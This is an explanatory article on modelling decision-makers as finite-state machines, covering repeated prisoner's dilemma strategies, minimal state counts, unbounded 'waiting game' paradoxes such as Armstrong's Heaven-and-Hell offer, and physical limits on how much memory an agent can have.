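# Decision-makers as finite-state machines: how limited memory restricts the plans an agent can carry out

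## What does it mean to treat a decision-maker as a finite-state machine?

A finite-state machine (finite automaton) is a mathematical model of a device with limited memory. It has a fixed, finite set of internal states, and what it does next depends only on its current state and what it observes. Economists and computer scientists use these machines to model decision-makers, such as people, firms or programs, that must act repeatedly and cannot remember everything that has happened. Decision theorists and game theorists usually define a good plan without asking whether anything could carry it out. Some of the plans they recommend need more memory than any finite machine has, and many others need more than a machine of a given size has.

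A complete plan is called a policy, or a strategy where there are opponents. It is a rule that fixes what the agent does after every possible history, and very many rules fit this definition. Suppose an agent meets the same opponent for n rounds, and each has two possible actions. Halpern (2008), in *Computer Science and Game Theory*, counts 2^n − 1 histories after which the agent may have to act, and so 2^(2^n − 1) strategies. Five rounds give 31 histories and a little over two billion strategies. For a hundred rounds, as Neyman points out in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, the number of strategies has more digits than there are letters in all the world's books.

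A person would follow hardly any of these strategies. Halpern notes that people rely on simple rules of thumb, and a finite-state machine can often capture such a rule. He traces the approach in economics to papers that Neyman and Ariel Rubinstein published in 1985 and 1986.

### Two machines for the prisoner's dilemma

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). In *An Approximate Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium Computation Technique for Repeated Games*, Burkov and Chaib-draa (2010) give each player 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets −1. Whatever the other player does, defecting gives a player one unit more than cooperating (3 instead of 2, or 0 instead of −1). So a player who faces the game once does best to defect, and two such players get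 0 each, though they could have had 2 each by cooperating. If the same two players meet repeatedly, today's action can depend on what happened before, which requires memory.

A machine for the repeated game has five parts. There is a finite set of states, a starting state q₁ among them, and a set of possible observations, which here are the opponent's two actions. An action rule f assigns one action to each state. A transition rule g assigns a next state to each combination of present state and observation. In round t the machine plays f(q_t), observes the opponent's action o_t, and moves to the state

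q_{t+1} = g(q_t, o_t).

What happens in round 3 can affect what the machine does in round 50 only through the chain of states in between. The machine does not need to observe its own action, since its state already determines that action.

Two famous strategies, tit-for-tat and grim trigger, can each run on a two-state machine. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last action. Grim trigger cooperates until the opponent defects, then defects in every later round. Both machines start in state 1.

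| Machine | State | Action | Next state if the opponent plays C | Next state if the opponent plays D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | C | 1 | 2 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2 | D | 1 | 2 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | C | 1 | 2 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | D | 2 | 2 |

The tables differ in only one entry, which lets tit-for-tat return from state 2 to state 1 but keeps grim trigger in state 2. The effect is visible when each machine plays five rounds against an opponent that defects in round 2 and cooperates in the other four, regardless of what the machine does.

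| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's action | C | D | C | C | C | |
| Tit-for-tat: state | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | |
| Tit-for-tat: action | C | C | D | C | C | |
| Tit-for-tat: payoff | 2 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Grim trigger: state | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | |
| Grim trigger: action | C | C | D | D | D | |
| Grim trigger: payoff | 2 | −1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 10 |

Grim trigger does better here only because this opponent keeps cooperating while losing a unit every round. The opponent collects 8 against tit-for-tat and 2 against grim trigger. In most of the interesting cases the opponent reacts, and it may be a finite-state machine too. If both players are machines, play must eventually repeat. Whenever they return to an earlier pair of states, play continues as it did the first time. Machines with m₁ and m₂ states have only m₁ × m₂ pairs of states, so, as Neyman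 shows, play enters a cycle no longer than that product.

### States, bits and tapes

A state is everything the machine carries from one moment to the next. If an agent keeps a notebook, its state includes the notebook's contents as well as whatever is in its head. One bit distinguishes two states, so m bits of memory give 2^m states, and a machine with n states needs log₂ n bits, rounded up. Tit-for-tat needs one bit. Ten bits give 1,024 states, and three hundred give about 2 × 10^90, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (usually estimated at around 10^80). An ordinary laptop without external storage is a finite-state machine with a very large number of states.

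A Turing machine, the standard model of general computation, has a finite-state control and an unlimited tape divided into cells that each hold one symbol. At every step, the machine reads the symbol under its head and looks up that symbol and its current control state in a finite rule table. The table entry determines which symbol to write, whether to move the head left or right, and which control state comes next. The machine's future behavior therefore depends on its whole configuration, which consists of the control state, the contents of the tape and the position of the head. A configuration corresponds to a state in a finite-state machine, but a Turing machine has infinitely many possible configurations. If the tape is limited to L cells, the number of configurations is finite and the machine is a finite-state machine. With k control states and two symbols, it has at most k × L × 2^L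 configurations, which is 51,200 for five control states and ten cells.

An agent's "size" can mean its number of states, its working memory or the length of its program, and confusing these leads to wrong answers about what the agent can do. The policy "cooperate 999,999 times, then defect for ever" needs a million states, for a reason given below. But it needs only 20 bits of working memory, since 2^20 is 1,048,576, and its program is a couple of lines long: add one to a counter, then check whether the counter has reached the limit. An agent that repeatedly plays a fixed list of a million actions with no pattern also needs a million states, and 20 bits to keep its place. But its program has to contain the list, so the program is about a million bits long. The list isn't working memory, because it never changes while the agent runs, but it still has to be stored.

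The complete rule table of an n-state machine with two actions and two observations takes about n(1 + 2 log₂ n) bits to write out, because each state needs one bit for its action and log₂ n bits for each of its two next states. A machine with a million states has a working memory of 20 bits, but its table takes roughly 41 million bits. Neyman gives a matching estimate that the number of strategies machines of size m can carry out grows exponentially in m log m. Only machines with very regular tables have short programs. How long an agent can wait before it acts depends heavily on whether the limit is on its states or on its program.

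### How many states does a policy need?

The same policy can run on machines of different sizes, since adding useless states doesn't change the policy. The interesting number is the fewest states a machine needs to carry out the policy, and there is an exact test for it.

Given a policy and a history h, the continuation policy is the rule for acting after h. It responds to any further sequence of observations as the original policy would respond to h followed by that sequence. Two histories can share a state exactly when they leave the same continuation policy. Burkov and Chaib-draa give an example with tit-for-tat. In one history, both players cooperate for two rounds. In another, first one player defects alone, then the other does, and then both cooperate. Both histories end in mutual cooperation, so two tit-for-tat players will behave the same way after either one, and the two histories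 can be stored as one state without loss.

The minimum number of states is therefore the number of different continuation policies. A machine that is in the same state after two histories will behave the same way after both, whatever it observes next, so histories with different continuation policies must lead to different states. This means the machine needs at least as many states as there are continuation policies. A machine with exactly that many states can carry out the policy. It has one state for each continuation policy, its action in each state is the first action of that continuation, and each observation moves it to the state for the continuation that remains. This works because two histories with the same continuation policy still have the same one after the same further observation.

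Neyman states the result for repeated games, and Ehud Kalai and William Stanford had noted it in a 1988 paper. A closely related result in automata theory, the Myhill–Nerode theorem, has been known since 1957 and is named after John Myhill and Anil Nerode. The theorem covers machines that read a string of symbols and output "yes" or "no". Two strings must lead to different states if adding the same ending to both can make the correct output "yes" for one and "no" for the other. A finite machine exists only if this rule sorts all strings into finitely many classes. If we write the opponent's past actions as a string and let "yes" mean "cooperate", the theorem applies directly to policies in the prisoner's dilemma.

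The states that some policies need are easy to count. "Always cooperate" has the same continuation after every history, so it needs only one state. Grim trigger has two continuations, one for histories in which the opponent has never defected and one for all other histories, so it needs two states.

The policy "cooperate T − 1 times, then defect for ever" needs T states. The number of cooperative rounds left starts at T − 1 and falls by one each round until it reaches zero. Each of these T values gives a different continuation policy, because the first defection comes at a different moment. The agent cooperates in every state but the last. Even when an agent repeats the same action, it needs a separate state for each round if it has to stop at the right time. With m bits of memory, the largest T it can manage is 2^m.

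No finite-state machine can carry out the rule "defect if the opponent has defected more often than it has cooperated, and otherwise cooperate", though it is easy to state and fairly natural to want to follow. Suppose the opponent has cooperated j times in one history and k times in another, where k is larger than j, and has never defected in either. If the opponent then defects j + 1 times in a row, defections outnumber cooperations in the first history but not in the second, so the rule calls for defection in the first and cooperation in the second. The two histories therefore need separate states. Since j and k can be any whole numbers, the rule has infinitely many continuation policies and would need infinitely many states.

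The machine has to keep track of the lead, which can grow without limit. A Turing machine can do this with a small rule table by keeping the tally on its tape. A finite-state machine can follow the rule only within a limited range. With 201 states (8 bits of memory), it can track the lead from −100 to +100 and stop counting at the ends, and it will act correctly as long as the true lead stays inside that range.

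The payoff lost through such an imitation depends on the game. Burkov and Chaib-draa cite a theorem of Kalai and Stanford about repeated games in which later payoffs count for less than earlier ones. The theorem covers any equilibrium (a set of strategies such that no player gains by changing only its own) that remains an equilibrium after every history. A finite machine that prescribes the actions of all the players can match the payoffs of such an equilibrium as closely as desired.

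A policy also covers many histories that never occur, so a machine that only has to produce the right actions in one particular course of play can be smaller. *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (2010) defines the complexity of a play for one player as the size of the smallest machine that produces this player's actions while the other player does her part. Neyman proved that a version of the continuation test also gives this number, with moments in the play replacing histories. The number can be lower because the machine can sometimes use the opponent's actions as a signal instead of counting rounds itself. Suppose a player has to cooperate for ten rounds and defect from the eleventh on. If the opponent cooperates throughout, this takes 11 states. If the opponent first defects in round ten, grim trigger does it with two. One player may therefore need more memory than the other for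 the same play. In the play that *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* analyses, which depends on a whole number k, player 1 needs k³ + 2k² + 1 states and player 2 needs k more.

### Costs, errors and extra memory

Counting states is a crude way to measure how hard a policy is to carry out. The basic model leaves out the work of computing transitions, so a machine that adds one to a counter every round can have the same number of states as one that works through a long calculation every round. The two small machines above, tit-for-tat and grim trigger, also have the same number of states, but tit-for-tat has to observe the opponent every round, whereas grim trigger could stop observing once it is in state 2.

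The basic model also assumes that machines never make mistakes, though a single mistake can greatly reduce their payoffs. If two tit-for-tat machines play each other and one defects by accident, the other defects in the next round, the first in the round after that, and they keep alternating. Each then averages 1 per round instead of 2, until there is another accident. Two grim-trigger machines do worse, because from the second round after an accidental defection both defect permanently and each gets 0 per round.

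*Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games* (Chen, Zhou and Wang, 2022) studies a game in which players may sit out a round and have a small probability of carrying out an action other than the one they intended. It shows that a deterministic strategy that responds only to the previous round never needs more than three states. Some of the strategies that sustain full cooperation when no one makes mistakes lose it after a single mistake, and the group can then get stuck alternating between rounds in which everyone defects and rounds in which everyone sits out. Others restore cooperation within three rounds. Whether cooperation recovers depends on how the transitions between states are arranged, not on the number of states.

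The basic model fixes the maximum number of states, but agents can often add memory. A person can buy a notebook, and a firm can hire a clerk. The agent then has to work out whether a policy with 100 states earns enough more than one with two states to cover the cost of the other 98.

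## Why ask how long an agent can wait?

In a waiting game, an agent may stop on any day. Its payoff is higher the later it stops, but lowest if it never stops. Memory limits how long the agent can wait and still stop, so it also limits the payoff. In many other problems, extra memory stops being useful at some point. For example, a thousand-state machine that plays tit-for-tat does no better than a two-state one. Philosophers became interested in waiting games because these games have no best policy, even for an agent with unlimited memory.

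### Problems with no best option

Stuart Armstrong's *Naturalism versus unbounded (or unmaximisable) utility options* (2013) gives a version of a puzzle in which God offers a deal to someone who has just died. They can go straight to Purgatory for ever, or first spend one day in Hell and then two days in Heaven. In this version, Purgatory is exactly midway between Heaven and Hell, so the deal is a good one. At the end of the day in Hell, God offers two more days in Heaven for one more in Hell, and he repeats the offer every evening. Anyone who declines goes to Heaven for the days already earned and never gets the offer again.

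If a day in Heaven counts as +1, a day in Hell as −1 and a day in Purgatory as 0, leaving after k days in Hell gives a total of −k + 2k = k.

| Days in Hell | Days in Heaven | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| All of them | 0 | −∞ |

Every evening the person compares leaving now, for a total of k, with leaving tomorrow, for k + 1. Tomorrow is better, so they accept the offer to stay. Each comparison is correct, but a person who acts on all of them stays in Hell for ever. They would get k + 1 only if they left tomorrow, and tomorrow they accept another offer. This never ends because there is no last offer. If God made only a hundred offers, the same reasoning would end on day 100, which would also be the best day to leave.

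Bartha, Barker and Hájek call this pattern "discontinuity at infinity" in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* (2014). As k grows, the policy "leave after k days" matches "never leave" on more and more days, and its payoff keeps rising, but the payoff for never leaving is far lower. They compare the result to intransitive preferences, such as preferring B to A, C to B and A to C.

Armstrong's simpler problem involves no waiting. Omega, an all-powerful being, asks an immortal agent to name any natural number and gives the agent that much utility (a numerical measure of how much the agent values an outcome). Omega also compensates the agent for the time and effort spent naming the number. Whatever number the agent names, a higher one would have been better.

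The same problem can arise when utility is bounded, as Armstrong shows by changing the rules. The agent now names a number r greater than 0 and receives 1 − r. No payoff can reach 1, but halving r always increases the payoff, so naming 0.005 instead of 0.01 raises it from 0.99 to 0.995. A waiting game can have the same problem. Suppose leaving on day k gives 1 − 1/k and never leaving gives −1. Day 10 gives 0.9, day 100 gives 0.99, and there is still no best day to leave. Armstrong concludes that the problem comes from unlimited options rather than unlimited utility. More exactly, it arises because the payoffs available to the agent have no maximum.

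The "procrastination paradox" ends in much the same way. Each agent in an endless line leaves a button for its successors to press because it trusts a proof that one of them will, so no one ever presses it. But the paradox concerns what agents can prove about their successors, not how much they can remember.

### The wine, the devil and the apple

The puzzle is older than Armstrong's post. In 1983 the philosopher John Pollock imagined a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which keeps improving forever, and asked when to drink it. Someone who always waits for the wine to get better never drinks it. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints the passage.

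Five years later Edward Gracely published the devil's offer, which Futility Closet's *The Devil's Game* (2012) summarises. Ms. C is in Hell, and the devil will let her play once for a place in Heaven. If she loses, she stays in Hell for ever. Her chance of winning is 1/2 today, 2/3 tomorrow and n/(n + 1) on day n, so waiting from day n to the next adds 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)). After a year her chance is about 0.997268, and another day would add about 0.000007. The prize is infinite joy, and 0.000007 times infinity is still infinite, while a day of torment does finite harm. So waiting another day always seems worthwhile. Gracely pointed out that this reasoning defeats itself, because she would stay in Hell for ever to improve her chance of leaving.

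Ms. C's difficulty disappears if escape has a large but finite value. Suppose escape is a million times as good as one day of torment is bad. On day n, the gain from waiting another day is then 1,000,000/((n + 1)(n + 2)), measured in days of torment. This first falls below 1 on day 999, so she should play that day.

Discounting the future also limits how long it is worth waiting. In *Gambling with the devil*, Bertram (2003) posed a variant in which a prisoner picks the day on which the devil tosses a coin for his freedom. The devil tosses once if it is the first day, twice if it is the second and so on, and a single head sets the prisoner free. By day 20 the chance of failure is below one in a million. Several readers answered that the right day depends on how heavily the prisoner discounts the future. If each day counts for 0.9999 as much as the day before, the best day to ask is day 13.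 With the same discount, Ms. C should play on day 99 or day 100, which are equally good.

Another reader, Neel Krishnaswami, proposed a ceiling on total utility. Kieran Healy replied that the ceiling was arbitrary, because its only purpose was to avoid the puzzle. A ceiling also isn't enough in general. In the game with payoff 1 − 1/k, for example, the payoff stays below 1 but keeps rising, so it has no peak. Finite prizes and discounting help Ms. C because they give her total payoff a peak. In a waiting game, a later day has a higher payoff even after counting impatience, boredom and anything else the agent cares about.

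Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, discuss the same Heaven-and-Hell deal, with Donald Trump as the man who keeps accepting. They say Donald's mistake is to judge each offer without asking which later offers he will accept. They then describe a case without that mistake. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, and Eve may take any of them, but God will expel her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. Above all she wants to stay, and after that to eat as much apple as possible. Whatever she does with the other pieces, taking piece 1 is better than leaving it, because one piece can't turn a finite number into an infinite one. The same holds for every other piece, so she takes them all and is expelled.

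If Eve decides on all the pieces at once, the argument fails because it relies on a rule that is safe only with finitely many options. Suppose someone is choosing an outfit from a finite wardrobe, and the green trousers go better with everything than any other trousers do. Some outfit must be best, and it must include the green trousers, because otherwise swapping them in would improve it. Eve has no best combination of pieces, so she can't use this reasoning to decide which ones to take. Arntzenius and colleagues think there is then no single answer to what she should do. Her options can only be ranked, with two pieces better than one and three better than two. If her utility has an upper limit, "take a very large number" is useful advice because it gets her close to that limit. If utility rises in proportion to the amount of apple, the advice doesn't help, since there is no limit for her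 to get close to, whether she takes ten pieces or a million.

If Eve decides piece by piece, it matters whether she can bind herself to a plan. If she can, she can commit to taking the first million pieces and no more, and she keeps the Garden. The commitment has to be extremely firm. Even if her chance of lapsing at each later piece is only one in ten million, independently of the others, she will take infinitely many pieces with probability 1. If she can't bind herself and is sure that her current choice has no effect on later ones, Arntzenius and colleagues accept that rationality requires her to take every piece. In their view, she then loses the Garden because she can't bind herself, not because she is irrational.

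*Deciding and time* (2014) applies the same distinction between deciding all at once and deciding step by step to Gracely's puzzle. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) rejects the defence of Eve's rationality. He argues that if we excuse a decision rule whenever the only agents it ruins are those that cannot bind themselves, surprising consequences follow for several other debates in decision theory.

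A deterministic finite-state machine has no separate ability to bind itself, because its rule table already determines what it will do on every later day, including the day it stops, if there is one. Armstrong's argument treats people in much the same way.

### From infinitely many options to finitely many policies

Armstrong assumes what he calls naturalism, meaning that the agent is a physical process, deterministic or partly random, with no free will that could override the laws of physics. He gives the agent an hour to think about God's offer. If the agent is deterministic, what it decides in that hour determines everything it does afterwards.

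The agent only has to make what Armstrong calls an interim decision, about what to do next, rather than settle on a day to leave. It might ignore the problem and sing songs, reason about itself as an algorithm, pick a number N and accept the deal until day N, resolve to refuse every deal, or put off the choice for another hour. In one hour the agent can consider only finitely many such decisions, and it can estimate an expected utility for each (the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities). A finite list of numbers always has a largest, so some interim decision is best even though no leaving day is. Randomness inside the agent doesn't change this, because expected utility already averages over it.

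The estimates depend on what the agent knows about itself. An agent with no self-discipline may expect that after one yes it will keep saying yes for ever, in which case every option except immediate refusal is worth −∞. If an agent with perfect discipline picks N = 1,000, it will get 1,000. Armstrong doesn't need to assume that the agent can bind itself, because weak willpower only lowers some of the estimates.

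But putting the decision off can bring back the original problem. If "think for another hour" looks best every hour, the agent thinks for ever. Armstrong answers that each estimate must cover the final result, so an agent that foresees endless delay will value delay at −∞. But he allows that an agent may overestimate its future willpower, and could then delay for ever while believing at every moment that it was doing the best thing. The hour is only a convenient length. He notes that with steps of a second, the agent would nearly always choose "think some more".

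Infinite payoffs cause a further difficulty, which Armstrong doesn't deal with in the argument itself. If every interim decision carries even a tiny chance of staying in Hell for ever, they all have an expected utility of −∞, so expected utility can't rank them. This can't happen in the game that has a payoff of 1 − 1/k for leaving on day k and −1 for never leaving, because a one-in-a-million chance of getting stuck lowers the expected payoff by at most two millionths.

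Armstrong also states the argument in terms of policies. The agent chooses among the different agents it could become, and wants the one that stays longest without staying for ever. He suggests several candidates:

- Count the days, and leave on losing count.
- Leave at random, with probabilities chosen in advance.
- Work out the busy beaver number for a machine like oneself (roughly, the longest such a machine can run before it halts), and leave near that day.
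- Accept that one probably can't compute that number, and use a fast-growing function that one can compute. Armstrong names the Ackermann function, whose value for the inputs 4 and 2 already has 19,729 digits.
- Use the Ackermann function to set how many days to spend devising a policy, then carry out the policy.
- Leave as soon as possible, for fear of falling into a loop.
- Accept every deal, and rely on eventually saying the wrong thing to God by accident.

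The last two start from the same worry about making mistakes but recommend opposite things. Relying on accidents makes some sense here because a single refusal ends the game. It wouldn't help Eve, because her accidents would lead her to take more pieces.

The argument is easiest to check for a finite-state machine. While it waits, a deterministic machine receives the same offer every day, so each of its n states either stops the machine or leads to one of the n states. There are therefore (n + 1)^n possible rule tables, which is 9 for two states and about 26 billion for ten. Each table leads to one stopping day or to none at all. Since there are finitely many results, at least one is at least as good as all the others.

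Armstrong concludes that "some agents are just better than others". In an ordinary finite problem, he says, any agent can list the options, take its time and choose the best. In the Heaven-and-Hell problem, each agent has its own maximum, which he links to its busy beaver number, and agents with the same resources may still get very different results because they decide differently. God, who could carry out any policy, would have infinitely many to choose from, and none of them is best. Armstrong advises everyone else to estimate the largest whole number they can compute and store, and to endure that many days.

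### Does a best feasible policy settle anything?

Some readers thought Armstrong had changed the subject. One commenter compared the problem to finding the largest integer, which also has no solution. The commenter said that looking at limits on storage or computing power only avoids the difficulty, because for any proposed agent it is trivial to describe another that waits longer. This is true of an agent that can pick any day. But a person in Hell who can keep count only up to a million gains nothing from someone else's ability to count to a billion.

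In *The Number Choosing Game*, Chris Leong, writing as casebash (2016), drew the more drastic conclusion that no agent can be perfectly rational in a game where the player names a number and receives that much utility. If perfect rationality means maximising utility, no choice qualifies, because there is always a larger number. The agent that names 2 is more rational than the agent that names 1, and so on without end. The same problem arises if the number must be below 100, because there is always a larger number that is still below 100.

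casebash adds a coin game that starts with 100 units. Each head triples the player's total and a tail wipes it out, so every further toss multiplies the expected total by 1.5. A player who plans to stop after ten tosses can expect about 5,767 units on average, though with a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of getting nothing. One who plans never to stop is certain to lose everything.

The commenters disagreed mainly about the word "rational". dxu thought the argument begged the question, since it defines rationality as reaching a maximum and then describes a world without one. Vaniver pointed out that in linear programming, a method for maximising a quantity under constraints, "unbounded" is one of the standard answers. He thought the right response was to mark such a problem as unsolvable and move on. Silver_Swift objected that the player still has to name some number. gjm saw no reason to define rationality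 as always taking the optimal action, since we can still call one action more rational than another. Arntzenius and colleagues had said much the same about Eve. casebash replied that perfect rationality ought to mean being more rational than any other agent, and by that standard the conclusion does follow. But that conclusion hardly weakens Armstrong's position, since he never claimed that an unlimited agent has a best choice. casebash also grants that in our universe, where lives are finite and speaking takes time, some number would be the best to name.

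One anonymous commenter defended never stopping. The commenter argued that time in the game has no end, so a player who keeps talking has not lost at any moment and could always stop later and beat anyone who has already stopped. Slider answered that a player who never finishes gets nothing, which is less than the payoff for a two-digit number. They disagree about whether to judge a policy by the payoff still available at each moment or by the payoff it actually delivers over all of time. Waiting games use the delivered payoff, which makes never stopping the worst policy.

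Other readers wanted to keep such problems out of decision theory by restricting which utility functions a rational agent may have. One commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that without a ceiling on utility, one can construct a gamble with infinite expected utility. If the agent has a 1/2^n chance of an outcome worth at least 2^n, for every n, each outcome adds at least 1 to the total. Another noted that Leonard Savage's axioms for rational preference already imply a ceiling. But the available options may approach a ceiling without reaching it, as the problem with 1 − r shows, so the restriction must also require that some available option attains the highest utility. A reply in the same thread said that an agent can profit from God's offers without satisfying any such condition, to which someone answered that the goal is to maximise utility, not merely to profit.

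Arntzenius and colleagues regard bans on infinite options or unbounded utility as a "craven line of retreat", to be used only as a last resort. They argue that some preferences that seem perfectly coherent require unbounded utilities. Their example is a Methuselah who would give up a guaranteed dollar for any nonzero chance of living longer, however small, if that chance offered enough extra years. Armstrong's approach needs no such ban, because it restricts what the agent can do and lets it value anything.

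Armstrong's argument depends on the number of feasible policies being finite, and he assumes that the agent gains no resources in Hell. If it could buy another notebook every year, it would have a best policy for each number of notebooks but no best number of notebooks, and the original problem would return. When the list is finite and the payoffs are comparable, a best policy exists, but Armstrong gives no way to find it. He expects that most agents won't find theirs, or anything close to it, because the search is itself a policy that an agent may carry out well or badly. Even the 26 billion tables for ten states are far more than a ten-state agent could write down, let alone compare.

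## How long can a machine with n states wait?

If every day looks the same to a deterministic machine with n states, it can wait at most n − 1 days and still stop. A machine that counts the days reaches this limit, so there is no need to compare all 26 billion tables to find the best one.

### The repetition argument

When every day brings the same observation, the machine's state today determines its state tomorrow. Suppose it is in state 4 on day 3 and is still waiting when it returns to state 4 on day 8. It will then repeat what it did from day 3 to day 7 forever, and never stop. A machine that does stop must therefore be in a different state every day until then. It stops in one of its n states, so it can wait for at most n − 1 days.

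A counter waits this long by starting in state 1, moving up one state each day, and stopping at state n. The same rule works for any n, so the best policy is easy to write down.

With ten states, 362,880 tables wait the full nine days, but they are all this counter with its states in a different order. About 71% of tables never stop, so someone who filled in a table at random would probably get the worst possible payoff. Running the machine for n days is enough to check a table in advance, because a machine that is still waiting on day n will wait for ever.

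A machine with m bits of memory can wait at most 2^m − 1 days. Ten bits allow 1,023 days, a little under three years. Each extra bit doubles the wait and adds a day, so 20 bits allow about 2,900 years and 43 bits allow 24 billion years, longer than the universe has existed. The same limit applies to a player who has to count the rounds of a game, but not to a machine that can toss coins.

These figures assume that the machine changes state once a day, so it needs a signal that a day has passed. In Armstrong's problem, God's evening offer is that signal. Without one, a ten-bit machine that changes state every second has to stop within 1,023 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Only memory that survives from one day to the next extends the wait, so extra workspace for adding one to the count doesn't help if the machine clears it before the next offer.

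The computer scientist Marvin Minsky observed that a system with only a few hundred parts would need longer than the present age of the universe to run through all its possible states, according to the notes on computation from the online teaching site Complexity Explorer. This is true even for a machine that changes state once every Planck time, about 5.4 × 10^−44 seconds, the scale at which quantum effects and gravity become comparably strong. With 203 two-state parts, such a machine could have run since the Big Bang without repeating a state.

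### When the days look different

A machine can wait longer if it can distinguish some days from others. Suppose it observes the day of the week. If it is in state 4 on a Monday and again on a Thursday, it need not repeat itself, because the two observations may lead to different next states. It must repeat itself only if it returns to the same state on the same weekday. With n − 1 waiting states and seven weekdays, it can therefore wait at most 7(n − 1) days. A counter that starts on a Monday and moves up one state every Sunday achieves this. With ten bits of memory, it waits 7,161 days, almost 20 years.

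If a display shows the number of days waited so far, the machine has to read that number digit by digit, because its finite rule table can't have an entry for every possible number. If it could read any number in one step, the display would remove the limit, and the machine would need only two states to wait a million days.

Suppose the display shows the number in binary, starting with 0 on the first day. It may add leading zeros, so the machine must treat 0101 and 101 alike. The machine keeps no memory of previous days. Each day it begins in the same starting state, reads the digits from left to right, and stops for good if it finishes in a stopping state.

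The repetition argument now applies to the digits. The machine is in some state before the first digit and after each digit, so it passes through n + 1 states as it reads n digits. Since it has only n different states, it must visit at least one of them twice. If we cut out the digits between the two visits, the machine still ends in the same state. Any string of n or more digits that makes it stop can therefore be shortened, so the shortest such string has at most n − 1 digits. The largest number with n − 1 binary digits is 2^(n−1) − 1, so the machine waits fewer than 2^(n−1) days.

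A machine that checks for n − 1 ones in a row waits exactly 2^(n−1) − 1 days. If the display omits leading zeros, every number after 0 begins with a 1 that carries no information, and the limit rises to 2^n − 1 days.

| What a ten-state machine observes | Longest wait before it stops |
|---|---|
| The same thing every day | 9 days |
| The day of the week | 63 days |
| The number of days waited, in binary with leading zeros | 511 days |

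The machine with the binary display retains nothing overnight, and the display stores the count. The display needs nine binary digits to reach 511, and a machine with nine bits of memory and no display could also wait 511 days. The machine with the display uses its ten states only to recognise the right number when it appears.

### Tally marks, calendars and alarm clocks

A prisoner who scratches a mark on the wall every morning uses the wall as memory. If the wall has room for ten marks and she stops when it is full, she waits ten days. If she writes binary digits in the same ten spaces and rubs them out as needed, she can wait 1,023 days. Both methods require very little memory in her head because the wall stores the count, so the ability to wait for years belongs to the prisoner and the wall together, not to her alone.

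Whether to count the wall as part of the agent depends partly on what we want to know. A psychologist who studies how much people can keep in their heads has good reason to leave it out. If we want to know how long an agent can wait, it is sensible to count any record that the agent itself changes and later acts on. The prisoner's marks qualify, and so do the days she crosses off on a printed calendar. A calendar that a guard turns every morning belongs to her surroundings, because it would show the same date whatever she did, and the date she reads on it is an observation.

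This rule only determines whether we count the memory as part of the agent or part of the problem. If we don't count the calendar as part of the agent, we have to say that the problem supplies one, as in the weekday example. Otherwise we would credit the agent with a wait that it couldn't manage in a cell without a calendar.

An alarm clock is a borderline case, since it runs by itself but the agent sets it. If she sets it for 5,000 days from now, she can forget the number and wait for the bell. But the clock must be in a different state on each of those days, or it would cycle through the same states and never ring, so it needs at least 13 bits of its own memory. Because she chose the setting and acts on the bell, the clock counts as part of her memory under the rule above.

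An endless wall would be the tape of a Turing machine, and the n − 1 bound would no longer apply.

### How many states can a physical object have?

Real walls end, and physics also limits how much information an object of a given size can hold. Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, takes the number of bits in a system to be the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct quantum states available to it. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived a ceiling on this number in 1981. An object with total energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R can hold at most

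2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits,

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, c is the speed of light, and E includes the energy of the object's mass (mc²). For a brain with a mass of 1.5 kg and a radius of 6.7 cm, this gives about 2.6 × 10^42 bits. Lloyd notes that black holes attain the bound. An actual brain stores far less, but no agent of that size and mass could store more.

Lloyd estimates that the matter in the observable universe could hold about 10^90 bits if all of it turned into radiation, which would give it the greatest possible number of states. The total rises to about 10^120 bits if gravity can also store information, but he treats this figure as provisional because there is no complete quantum theory of gravity. Both figures are accurate only to within a few powers of ten at best. The table converts them into waiting times, on the unrealistic assumption that the agent uses every bit to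 count days.

| Memory | Bits | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| Ten bits | 10 | 1,023 days |
| All computers in 2001 (Lloyd's deliberately high estimate) | 10^21 | A number of days with about 3 × 10^20 digits |
| Brain-sized object at Bekenstein's limit | 2.6 × 10^42 | About 7.8 × 10^41 digits |
| Matter in the observable universe | 10^90 | About 3 × 10^89 digits |
| The same, with gravity | 10^120 | About 3 × 10^119 digits |

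No agent could come close to exhausting such a counter. Lloyd estimates that the universe could have performed at most about 10^120 elementary operations since it began, and a 399-bit counter could give each of them its own number. An agent with a few hundred bits for counting is far more likely to run out of time or energy, or to break down, than to run out of states.

In *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, Hibbard uses the limit of 10^120 bits to argue that theories of artificial agents should do without infinite sets. The limit allows only finitely many agent programs, so some procedure can in principle determine whether each one halts. Running a machine for as many steps as it has states, as described above, is such a procedure, but it is far too slow to use on a machine with even a few hundred bits of memory. Hibbard considers inaccurate models of the environment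 and limits on memory and speed more serious problems for agents than undecidability.

### Could a being with finite memory live for ever?

Lloyd's totals describe the universe at its present age. In his model, more galaxies come into view over time, and the memory capacity, when gravity is included, grows with the square of the universe's age. The repetition argument would not apply to an agent that could keep adding memory. Physicists have debated whether this is possible, though in connection with survival rather than waiting games.

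In *Time without end* (1979), Dyson supposed that consciousness depends on structure rather than on any particular material, so living things could move into ever colder bodies as the universe cools. At half the temperature, a creature would live half as fast and use a quarter as much energy per year. But below a certain temperature, it couldn't radiate its waste heat quickly enough. Dyson's solution was for the creature to hibernate for a growing share of the time, still radiating heat while it sleeps. In his example, the number of conscious moments up to time t grows without limit, as t^(1/4), but the total energy used is finite. A society as complex as present-day humanity would need about as much energy in total as the Sun radiates in eight hours.

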